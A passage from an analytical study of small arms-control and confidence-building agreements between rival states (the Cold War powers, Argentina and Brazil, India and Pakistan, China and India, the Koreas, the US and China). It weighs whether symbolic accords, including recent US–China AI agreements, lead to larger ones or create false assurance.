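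Some of the deepening came before Gorbachev, so his leadership cannot fully explain it. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader until 1982, had agreed in 1981 that CBMs could cover all of European Russia if the West made a matching concession, and in 1983 the Madrid meeting set the terms for the Stockholm conference. Without those decisions, Gorbachev would have had to start a new conference and argue over its scope. The small agreements probably brought the Stockholm accord forward by some years, to 1986, and they gave the CFE negotiators a head start. They do not seem to have made the Soviet Union willing to give up its advantage in tanks.

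The Helsinki Final Act may also have helped to bring about the CFE Treaty through its promises on human rights. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that these promises gave dissidents in Eastern Europe a text to hold their governments to, and that this contributed to the end of communist rule. If so, the Final Act helped by changing who governed the Warsaw Pact countries, which advance notice of military exercises could hardly have done alone.

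### Why the European measures deepened

Both the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Final Act provided for further meetings, so regular meetings alone cannot explain why only the European measures deepened so much. In Europe, diplomats could trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. At Madrid, for example, Western governments accepted a security conference that Moscow wanted as part of a package that included promises on human rights. The naval delegates could not make similar bargains because they had authority to discuss little beyond how ships and aircraft behaved.

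The naval talks lasted partly because they were narrow. Officers could admit a mistake in private without making their governments look weak, and Afghanistan was not on the agenda. But their narrowness also kept any trust between the navies from extending far beyond them. When Soviet officers said in 1980 that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan, they were asking the Americans to judge the navy separately from the government that commanded it. American officials could do so and still have no more reason to trust Soviet promises about missiles.

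Compliance was also easy to check in both cases. A captain can photograph a ship that comes too close, and 13,000 troops on exercise are hard to hide. But for the deeper European commitments, governments wanted on-site inspections, which Moscow had refused for decades. Once Moscow accepted inspectors, negotiators could limit things that satellites could not reliably count, such as missiles in storage.

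The deepest agreements did not last the longest. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. The Vienna Document remained in place, but Russia did not attend a meeting that Ukraine called under it in February 2022 about the Russian troops massing near Ukraine's border. The American and Russian navies held an annual review of the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 2021, the most recent that Anthony and colleagues record.

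## Small agreements between other rival states

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil had plans for war against each other and partly secret nuclear programmes. Since 1991 each has let the other inspect its nuclear plants. India and Pakistan, China and India, and the two Koreas also signed limited military agreements, but none of these pairs has gone nearly as far.

### Argentina and Brazil

The worst quarrel between Argentina and Brazil was over the water of the Paraná River, where Brazil and Paraguay were building the Itaipu hydroelectric dam a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. The three countries settled the dispute in October 1979. In May 1980 João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and the two military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. It covered joint research and exchanges of nuclear material but gave neither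 country a right to inspect the other's plants.

In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) compare former officials' memories with declassified papers and find that Argentina and Brazil tried and failed four times between 1967 and 1979 to draft a nuclear agreement. The dam settlement seems to have made an agreement possible. If so, nuclear cooperation began after the two governments had resolved their largest dispute, which is almost the opposite of starting small.

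Enriching uranium produces fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs. In November 1983 Argentina announced that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. It told Brazil's president first, in a personal letter. The news surprised Brazilian officials but did not greatly alarm them. A diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires concluded that the plant had too little electricity to enrich uranium on a significant scale.

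A civilian, Raúl Alfonsín, became president of Argentina the next month. In March 1985, as Brazil's generals handed power to another civilian, José Sarney, Alfonsín proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants. Brazil refused but agreed to a working group. The two presidents met that November and declared their nuclear programmes peaceful. Sarney toured Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín toured Brazil's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988. The working group became a permanent committee that same month. Scientists and technicians also began visiting each other's plants.

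In November 1990 the next two presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, announced a common system of accounting for nuclear material. The following year they set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run it. Plant operators declare what material they hold, and inspectors from the other country visit the plants to check the declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects both countries.

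Some participants expected one step to lead to the next. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín to Iperó because he feared that cooperation, once started, would bring growing pressure for openness. He was right about this, and because he opposed the process, he had no reason to exaggerate its potential.

The return to civilian rule helps explain the later steps, but not the 1980 agreement, which generals signed. Alfonsín had wanted closer ties with Brazil since his election campaign and thought an arms race would endanger Argentine democracy, while Sarney used the nuclear talks to assert authority over the Brazilian military. But civilian rule was not enough by itself. Both new governments at first kept open the option of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*, and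 they took more than five years to agree on inspections. Mallea and colleagues conclude that cooperation began before democracy, which then deepened it. The 1980 agreement gave Alfonsín something to build on, but without a president like him it might have remained a research agreement.

American pressure is another possible common cause. A 1978 US law cut off nuclear technology to countries that would not open all their plants to international inspectors. Argentina and Brazil both thought the rules discriminated against them, and cooperation helped them resist the rules. The idea of mutual inspection also came from the United States. Paul Findley, a congressman from Illinois, proposed it in both capitals in 1977, three years before the first accord. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed it at once, but the Argentines kept returning to it.

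Equality helped too, as it had in the SALT talks. In 1987, Brazil announced that it too could enrich uranium. Rubens Ricupero, an adviser to Sarney, recalled that Brazil's nuclear establishment was easier to persuade after that because neither country was ahead.

Argentina may sometimes have trusted Brazil too much. In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that the air force had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for storing nuclear waste, and Argentina didn't ask for more reassurance because relations were so good. In 1990 Collor sealed a shaft there at a public ceremony, which suggests that the newspaper was right.

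### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan agreed on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of the sites covered every 1 January since 1992. The latest exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

India and Pakistan have an excellent record of complying with their non-attack agreement, but its obligations have not expanded since 1992. According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, each side has questioned whether the other's list of nuclear facilities is complete, and Pakistan has rejected Indian proposals to extend the agreement to civilian and economic targets.

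India and Pakistan made a more ambitious agreement in February 1999, nine months after both had tested nuclear weapons. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, and Pakistan's, Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and promised to warn each other of missile tests and nuclear accidents and to continue their moratoriums on nuclear testing. Meanwhile, Pakistani soldiers were crossing the line that divides Kashmir to occupy heights near Kargil. India discovered them in May, and the war that followed killed more than 500 Indian soldiers and an uncertain number of Pakistanis.

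Kydd's model of trust treats each state as a single actor, which doesn't fit Pakistan well. General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, had planned the Kargil operation, and Pakistanis still argue about how much Sharif, the prime minister, knew. Even if Sharif was sincere at Lahore, India could learn little from his signature about what the army would do.

The Lahore promises were still of some use. India and Pakistan turned the one on missile tests into a formal agreement in 2005 and the one on nuclear accidents into another in 2007, but neither agreement limited any weapons. The habit of giving warnings also did not extend very far. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and did not explain it publicly until two days later. Pakistan complained that India should have told it immediately.

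In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two countries fought for four days in May. Their senior military operations officers used an existing hotline to arrange the ceasefire. The two countries exchanged their lists of nuclear installations as usual the next January, although relations were still frozen, according to RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026). They also exchanged lists of prisoners that day, according to Syed's *Pakistan, India swap lists of nuclear sites, prisoners* (2026).

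After the April attack, India suspended a more demanding agreement, the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. The treaty limits what India may do with rivers that flow into Pakistan, and it had survived several wars. Suspending it put pressure on Pakistan, whose farms depend on the water, but neither country would have gained much by withholding a list of nuclear sites. The narrow agreements may have survived partly because breaking them offered so little benefit.

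### China and India

China and India fought a border war in 1962 and have never agreed where the Line of Actual Control between their forces runs. In 1993 they promised not to use or threaten force along it, to keep troops there to a minimum and to give notice of military exercises. A more specific agreement in 1996 banned gunfire and explosives within two kilometres of the line, restricted flights by combat aircraft within ten, and committed both sides to avoid exercises of more than about 15,000 troops nearby.

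In the 1996 agreement, the two governments also promised ceilings on troops, tanks, heavy guns and missiles near the border. To apply them, they first had to agree where the line was. They exchanged maps of the middle section, where they disagree least, but tried and failed to do the same for the western section in 2002. They never set the ceilings. Accords in 2005 and 2013 added rules for patrols that met, such as not following each other.

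On the night of 15 June 2020, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in Ladakh with stones, iron rods and clubs studded with nails. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths on its side. These were the first combat deaths on the border since 1975. India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said the Indian soldiers carried firearms but followed the long-standing practice of not using them, under the two countries' 1996 and 2005 agreements.

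The ban on gunfire probably saved lives that night, because a gun battle would have been harder to stop. It limited how soldiers could fight over the ground but gave neither government a reason to stop contesting it, and the soldiers fought with weapons the agreements had not mentioned.

The restraint then weakened. Both countries sent tens of thousands more troops to the border, and India allowed its commanders to authorise the use of firearms in extraordinary circumstances. That September soldiers fired warning shots, the first gunfire on the line in decades. A patrol arrangement in October 2024 eased the confrontation but did not settle where the line runs. Like the American and Soviet navies, the two armies had followed rules of conduct for years without their governments agreeing to limit forces.

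### The two Koreas

North and South Korea signed their Comprehensive Military Agreement on 19 September 2018, during a summit in Pyongyang. It created no-fly zones along the border and stopped artillery drills nearby. South Korea's *2020 Defence White Paper* reports that each side withdrew 11 guard posts from the demilitarised zone that November and that a joint group verified the work in December. A lack of verification can't explain why the agreement failed, because the Koreas had inspections within three months of their first step, while Argentina and Brazil took 11 years.

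A better explanation is that the agreement depended on a larger bargain. North Korea wanted relief from sanctions, and its talks with the United States broke down in Hanoi in February 2019. In June 2020 it blew up the two Koreas' liaison office. After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, South Korea suspended the no-fly zones, and the North then abandoned the whole agreement (Ji, 2026, *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone*). South Korea suspended the rest in June 2024.

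President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in Seoul a year later, has tried to restore the agreement. In February 2026 his unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said that South Korea would seek to bring back the no-fly zones, after South Korean civilians had flown drones into the North four times. But the American forces in South Korea did not agree, according to fnnews' *Chung Dong-young on USFK’s lack of consent for restoring no-fly zone* (2026). When Lee expressed regret in April for the drone flights, Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, called this "very fortunate and wise" (Fatimah, 2026, *North Korea welcomes Seoul regret over drones as 'wise'*). Lee's gesture fits Osgood's method, but Kim's polite reply was not a concession.

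On 21 September an explosion in the demilitarised zone injured three South Korean soldiers. According to *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* (Yi, 2026), the American-led United Nations Command blamed North Korean mines and called the incident a breach of the 1953 armistice, while the North called it a fabrication. In October South Korea again proposed military talks to verify where the border runs (Park, 2026, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*). In *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says* (Park, 2026), a retired general who once negotiated with the North says the two sides no longer recognise the same line on land. If he is right, they would have to agree on the line before they could restore limits measured from it, a problem China and India failed to solve.

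By late November the two governments had not agreed to revive the pact. Hwang (2026) reports in *Why Lee is keeping North Korea’s ‘enemy’ label despite his peace push* that South Korea's next defence white paper will still call the North's regime and military enemies. Lee said in a message for the agreement's eighth anniversary that relations can turn cold in a moment and that reversing this is several times harder (quoted in NewsTomato, *이 대통령 "9·19 선언이 이정표…북·미 대화 재개 최선"*, 2026). Ye and colleagues similarly found in the laboratory that groups that failed once seldom recovered.

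### What Argentina and Brazil had

| | Did later accords use earlier ones? | Did people or channels carry over? | Did commitments become more demanding? | Would a broader accord have come anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to mutual inspection | Possibly, but probably later |
| India and Pakistan | Yes, after Lahore | Yes | Slightly | None followed |
| China and India | Yes | Yes | Mostly on paper | None followed |
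| The two Koreas | No successor | Mostly lost | No, both sides suspended them | None followed |

India and Pakistan pass the first two tests, as do China and India, so reusing texts and channels was evidently not enough to produce arms control. Argentina and Brazil had also settled their main dispute before they signed any nuclear agreement. India still has border disputes with both China and Pakistan, and North and South Korea each say the other threatens them.

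Argentina and Brazil were also less afraid of each other than India and Pakistan are. Neither seems to have thought the other was close to a bomb, so a mistake about the other's intentions would not have been disastrous. Each also gained from the other's openness, because mutual inspection helped both answer American suspicions. India and Pakistan have no comparable reason to want each other's nuclear programmes to succeed.

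These four cases turned out so differently that they are useful to compare but prove no general rule. Argentina and Brazil had several advantages at once, so it is impossible to tell from their success alone which advantages mattered. Rivals also do not always need to settle their main dispute first. Egypt and Israel signed limited agreements to separate their forces in 1974 and 1975, while Israel still occupied most of the Sinai Peninsula. They made peace in 1979.

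## Whether symbolic agreements create false assurance

Goodwill may have made Argentina too ready to believe Brazil about the shafts at Cachimbo, and India too ready to trust Pakistan at Lahore. Critics of small agreements fear that a government will relax (lulling), that demand for a larger agreement will fade (substitution), or that one side will use the agreement as cover for breaking it. These fears need separate tests because a government can relax even if its rival is honest, a rival can cheat even if the other side is watching closely, and substitution can happen without anyone behaving badly.

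### Gray and the Senate sceptics

The strategist Colin Gray makes the best-known case against arms control in *House of Cards* (1992). His paradox is that the more two countries want to fight each other, the less they want to limit their weapons, so agreements between real enemies are either impossible or too minor to matter. Gray reviews the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear talks from 1969 onwards, and concludes that arms limitation reflected the state of international relations without changing it. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes a shorter version, that arms control "works best when least needed". In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), Gray compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Roman emperor Marcian's decree of 455 banning weapons exports to the barbarians, which was probably no more than an inconvenience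 to the Huns.

If Gray is right, small agreements cannot lead to larger ones, because they have no influence of their own. But an agreement that doesn't influence a rival can still harm a country that trusts it. Trachtenberg (2025, *Why Arms Control Must Fail*) thinks Americans are prone to such misplaced trust because they assume that opponents share their goals and that patient reasoning can overcome most disagreements. Other critics add that officials who have invested in a negotiation become reluctant to accuse the rival of cheating, because doing so might end the talks.

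Senators heard similar warnings throughout the Cold War. In August 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told them that their most serious reservation about the test ban was that it might cause euphoria in the West and reduce vigilance. The next month, a subcommittee under Senator John Stennis concluded that the treaty would put the United States at a serious military disadvantage. During the 1972 SALT I debate, Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment urging the president not to accept a later treaty that set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. In 1979 the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* argued that too many of the Nixon administration's reasons for the agreements had been mere optimism. Asman (1983) complained in *The Limits of Arm Control* that by tying the MX missile to progress in arms talks, Congress had in effect given Moscow a veto over an American weapon.

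### What agreements did to American defence effort

In a chapter of *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones examined whether arms control lulls governments or stimulates them. The book tests common claims about arms control against the record of past negotiations. A review in *Foreign Affairs* reported that its cases did not show agreements lulling the United States into spending less on defence, but "quite the contrary". The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the book and had an interest in that answer, although its director at the time, Kenneth Adelman, was sceptical of arms control.

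The 1963 test ban fits the finding well. The Joint Chiefs made their support depend on four safeguards, and Kennedy promised the Senate in writing that the government would carry them out.

| What the Joint Chiefs demanded | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| A vigorous programme of underground tests | Tested more often than before the treaty |
| Modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists | Kept both main laboratories designing new warheads |
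| Readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly | Kept a test base ready at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, but let the effort shrink in the 1970s |
| Better detection of foreign tests | Launched the first Vela detection satellites in October 1963 |

Not all of this effort resulted from the treaty. The Vela satellites, for example, had been in development since 1959. There is also a little evidence that the United States relaxed after signing, as its defence spending fell from about $55 billion in the 1964 financial year to about $51 billion in 1965. But Kennedy's missile build-up was nearing completion by then, which could explain the fall without any false assurance, and the Vietnam War soon pushed spending up again.

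In 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that he could support the SALT I agreements only if it also paid for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. He also asked for money to start work on a long-range cruise missile, which the agreements did not limit. Disputes about cruise missiles later held up SALT II. Cameron notes that the United States improved its weapons during the talks, and that this helped to reassure allies and domestic critics. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), recent scholars think that Washington pursued SALT far more competitively than earlier accounts suggested. Officials who saw the talks as part of the competition had little reason to become less vigilant.

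Missile defence is a better example of lulling after SALT I. In 1975 Congress voted to close the only American site, in North Dakota, just as it became fully operational. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow and later modernised it. But many members of Congress doubted that the 100 interceptors the ABM Treaty allowed could stop a Soviet attack, so they may have voted for closure simply to save money.

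More weapons spending is not necessarily a good result either. Bunn (1990), in *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, defends negotiated agreements but concedes that they are often used to justify new weapons as bargaining chips. A treaty that limits the number of missiles on each side also gives defence ministries a reason to spend the money on better ones. If an agreement stimulates defence effort, it has not lulled the country into complacency, but it may leave the arms race as dangerous as before.

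### Why the Senate matters

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), offer an explanation for the extra spending. In their model, the president knows whether a rival is likely to keep a treaty, but most legislators don't. A dovish president might want to cut defence spending even if the rival is going to cheat, so the president's assurances do little to persuade them. Legislators therefore look to hawkish colleagues who specialise in defence. In return for endorsing the treaty, these specialists can demand concessions, usually more defence effort in areas it does not cover. Their endorsement can persuade other legislators even when those legislators know about the bargain, as long as the specialists are hawkish enough.

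Kreps and her co-authors compare two pairs of treaties. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, easily won approval for theirs. Jimmy Carter nearly won approval for SALT II by promising more defence spending, but a series of crises then made senators think worse of the Soviet Union. Barack Obama got New START through the Senate after agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs' safeguards of 1963 were a similar concession.

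This makes the Cold War record less reassuring about AI than it first appears. Hawkish senators could demand safeguards because a treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate. The human-control affirmation and the incident channel needed no vote, so nobody had to promise better monitoring of Chinese AI or more money for American defences to win approval. The AI accords are much smaller than SALT I and give a government less reason to relax. But if they did create false assurance, no ratification debate would counteract it.

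### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence that unverified agreements can do harm. It opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. A country that suspects cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

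The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them working on weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had been responsible.

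The Biological Weapons Convention served as cover for the Soviet weapons programme. The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the 1920s, decades before the treaty, but the treaty gave it a reason to hide the work in civilian institutes. From 1987, members exchanged annual declarations about their laboratories as a confidence-building measure. This did not expose the deception, because the Soviet declarations left out the weapons programme.

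It is less clear that the convention gave the United States false assurance. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature, because his administration thought that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary and did not want poorer countries to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. Once the United States had closed its own programme, fewer of its scientists knew how to recognise one in another country, but this loss of expertise could have happened without the convention.

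The United States spent little on biological defence in the 1970s and several times as much in the 1980s, after the Sverdlovsk leak. This suggests that it had relaxed, though Nixon's decision explains that at least as well as the treaty does. American officials also did not simply trust the Soviet Union. In 1975 the Boston Globe reported their suspicions about Soviet plants, and in 1980 Washington asked Moscow to explain what had happened at Sverdlovsk. Their main problem was a lack of proof. The best early evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in 1989.

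Outside experts may have been more complacent than the government. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, White House reports alleged seven Soviet violations of arms control agreements in 1984, 13 in 1985 and 18 in 1986. A 1988 study directed by Gloria Duffy dismissed all but one of these allegations as inaccurate, ambiguous or no longer relevant. The exception was presumably a radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites had photographed in 1983 and which Moscow later admitted broke the ABM Treaty. But the White House had also correctly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The experts could recognise cheating that satellites had photographed, but they seem to have trusted Moscow too much about work inside laboratories.

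The Soviet Union would probably have kept its biological weapons even without the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention's most plausible harm is that it helped the Soviet Union hide them for longer. The US–China affirmation of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons could do similar harm if a government cited it to deflect questions about its nuclear command system.

### Fallout and the carbon tax

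The test ban also offers some evidence of substitution. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem. By 1964, a year after the treaty, only 16 per cent did, according to an essay by the historian Paul Boyer on the decline of anti-nuclear activism. Boyer thinks the treaty gave people the illusion that the danger had passed, and also blames the Vietnam War, which took up activists' time. The war didn't escalate until 1965, so it can't explain much of this fall, but the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis might.

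The public probably lost interest in the problem without changing its mind. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, examined more than 500 American opinion surveys and found that attitudes to arms control were fairly stable, while attention came in short bursts. Many people could therefore have kept favouring a comprehensive ban without pressing for one. Graham also found that once support reached about 60 per cent, public opinion could influence policy even when powerful officials disagreed. That influence depended partly on activists who understood public opinion and knew how to appeal to it. By the mid-1960s, many of those activists were campaigning about Vietnam.

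An experiment can separate these causes better than history can. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) asked Americans about a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could choose only whether to introduce the tax. Others could also introduce a "nudge", which would put households on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. These people could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so supporting the nudge did not require them to give up the tax. Support for the tax fell anyway:

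| Who answered, and what they read | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 people | 72% | 63% |
| About 400 people told more about the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 others told about its costs | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 told about its costs and offered a pensions nudge instead | 44% | 44% |
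| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The second and third differences could be due to chance, but the effect was clear across all the experiments. People seem to have treated the green nudge as a partial solution to the problem that a carbon tax addresses. They were not simply reluctant to approve two policies at once, because a nudge about retirement saving did not reduce support for the tax. By analogy, an AI incident channel could weaken demand for limits on AI, but a narcotics accord signed at the same summit should not.

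The graduates are the most worrying group, because more than half had held a job in which they influenced public policy. But the effect was easy to remove. In the last experiment, 70 per cent supported the tax when asked about it first, and 60 per cent when asked about the nudge first. When the researchers explained that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly, support for the tax rose to 72 per cent, while support for the nudge hardly changed. A government could therefore probably announce an incident channel without losing much support for stronger measures, if it were frank about how little the channel does.

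Participants in these experiments made hypothetical choices in a few minutes, and voters do not choose treaties from a list of options. The experiments show how substitution could begin, but not how long it would last. A small policy may also help a larger one over several years by creating officials and supporters with a stake in it, which a single survey can't detect.

### The charge against the AI accords

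Even before there were any accords, critics argued that AI diplomacy would create false assurance. When Biden and Xi discussed AI in November 2023, The Washington Times (2023) reported warnings that the administration must not trust China to keep any deal. The Gatestone Institute, a hawkish American think tank, has opposed any AI agreement with China, including one about nuclear command.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the fullest recent case, building on Gray. They argue that Beijing wants international controls on AI because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. In their view, China would also gain from slowing everyone else down because it trails in advanced models and chips. They think the United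 States should deny China chips, software and expertise instead.

Dodge and Hochberg also claim that past treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons they covered. A country that complies with a ban stops working on the weapon, while one that cheats keeps learning about it. The claim is plausible for biological weapons, although the United States stopped its work before the convention. It is less true of nuclear tests, since the 1963 treaty let American laboratories keep testing underground.

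Dodge and Hochberg wrote in July 2026, two months before the incident channel, and their argument applies mainly to agreements that limit AI. The channel sets no such limits for a government to break. A government could still misuse the channel by staying silent about an accident or sending a false explanation, but a false explanation would leave an American official worse off only if it replaced better information.

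Some supporters of an agreement or a dialogue accept that China may be untrustworthy. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that neither country has to rely on goodwill. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) calls for each side to see what the other fears and how it is managing the danger. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. If they are right, a dialogue could make the United States more vigilant, though China would also learn about American weaknesses.

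Symbolic accords may substitute for stronger ones even if both sides keep their word, which makes substitution a more serious objection than cover. When Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it "a big victory" for Biden. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* noted that the statement was not binding and that a formal agreement might never follow. Jake Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the affirmation may sound like low-hanging fruit, even though he was Biden's national security adviser at the time. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, warns that focusing only on what the two governments can agree on today could lock them into rules that technology makes obsolete, but thinks that doing nothing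 would be even worse.

So far there is little sign that the September accord displaced anything larger. Shortly before the summit, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on testing and using advanced AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in AI development. But both leaders had already rejected a slowdown, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as fear-mongering. Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the ratification study, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi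 summit?* (2026) that both countries value AI for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

Demand for a larger deal also continued after the summit. On 6 October Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposed threatening trade restrictions to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown. One article published less than two weeks after the summit is weak evidence that demand will last, since public interest in a test ban also took time to fade.

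### What lulling would look like today

The most direct evidence of false assurance would be a cut in some protective effort that the accords seem to make less necessary. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation might stop testing Chinese models, or the Pentagon might postpone a review of how AI could mislead nuclear commanders. A cut alone would not be enough, because budgets fall for many reasons. The case would be much stronger if officials cited the incident channel to justify the cut and protected similar work on dangers that no accord covered, such as Chinese biotechnology. It would also matter whether the danger had fallen, since spending less because a reliable warning system has made accidents less likely would not be a sign of false assurance.

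The United States tightened its chip controls during the Shenzhen summit, but this is only weak evidence against lulling, since a government can compete harder over chips while neglecting its plans for an AI accident. To test for substitution, researchers could repeat the carbon-tax experiment by telling a random half of respondents about the incident channel and then asking everyone whether they support verified limits on training AI. They could run this survey in both countries, but lulling would be much harder to detect in China, which publishes little about its spending on military AI or its nuclear command system.

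## US–China military communication and conduct agreements since 1998

The American and Chinese militaries signed small agreements long before their governments negotiated about AI. In 1998, they agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea. They set up a telephone link in 2008 and adopted rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015. These agreements are a closer comparison for AI arms control than most Cold War agreements because the same two governments would have to agree to any limits on AI.

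### What each agreement requires

In 1994, planes from an American aircraft carrier tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and China sent fighters to meet them. In 1996, the United States sent two carriers towards Taiwan after China fired missiles into nearby waters. The two countries' defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998, partly to make such encounters safer.

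The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1998) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings when both sides want them. Delegates can discuss subjects such as search and rescue or radio procedures only if both sides put them on the agenda. The agreement has no rules on how captains or pilots should behave. A government that can't attend a meeting only has to say so in writing.

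The United States and China held meetings for 16 years before they had any rules of their own to review there, whereas the Incidents at Sea Agreement gave American and Soviet crews rules from the start.

The 2008 defence telephone link gives senior defence officials in Washington and Beijing a secure line. But an official who wants to talk must first request a call, and the other side can refuse or not reply.

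In November 2014 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced two memoranda. The first is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014). Under one annex, the two sides brief each other on defence white papers and other policy announcements. Under the second, either side may invite the other to observe an exercise, with at least eight weeks' notice. Both annexes are voluntary, unlike the Stockholm rules of 1986, so despite its title the memorandum doesn't oblige either military to announce an exercise. However, the two sides promise to expand notifications "gradually" by adding annexes, which resembles the building-block theory.

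The second memorandum sets non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and an annex of September 2015 extended them to aircraft. Ships should tell each other what they are doing, avoid simulated attacks, and keep a safe distance, though the rules set no fixed distance. Under the annex, crews should also refrain from rude gestures. Another annex that month, to the notification memorandum, covers use of the telephone link in a crisis.

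### The collision near Hainan

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The three-year-old MMCA did little to end the crisis. American officers tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and got no answer. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, later complained that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to pick up the phone in difficult situations. Diplomats settled the matter with a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

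The agreement was more useful afterwards. The two militaries held a special meeting under it in Guam that September and an annual meeting the following April. The State Department's Office of International Information Programs (2002) described the annual meeting as professional and cooperative, and the Americans toured a Chinese naval ship. But the April meeting was only the third annual meeting, although the agreement was in its fifth year.

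The two sides also disagreed about whether the EP-3 should have been there. A country's exclusive economic zone can reach 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its coast. The United States holds that foreign militaries may operate freely in these zones, including to gather intelligence, while China says that surveillance there threatens its security. According to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*, the MMCA was part of Washington's effort to resolve this disagreement. The agreement's stated purpose is a common understanding of military activities that accord with international law, but the two governments disagree about what that law allows.

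### Breaks over Taiwan

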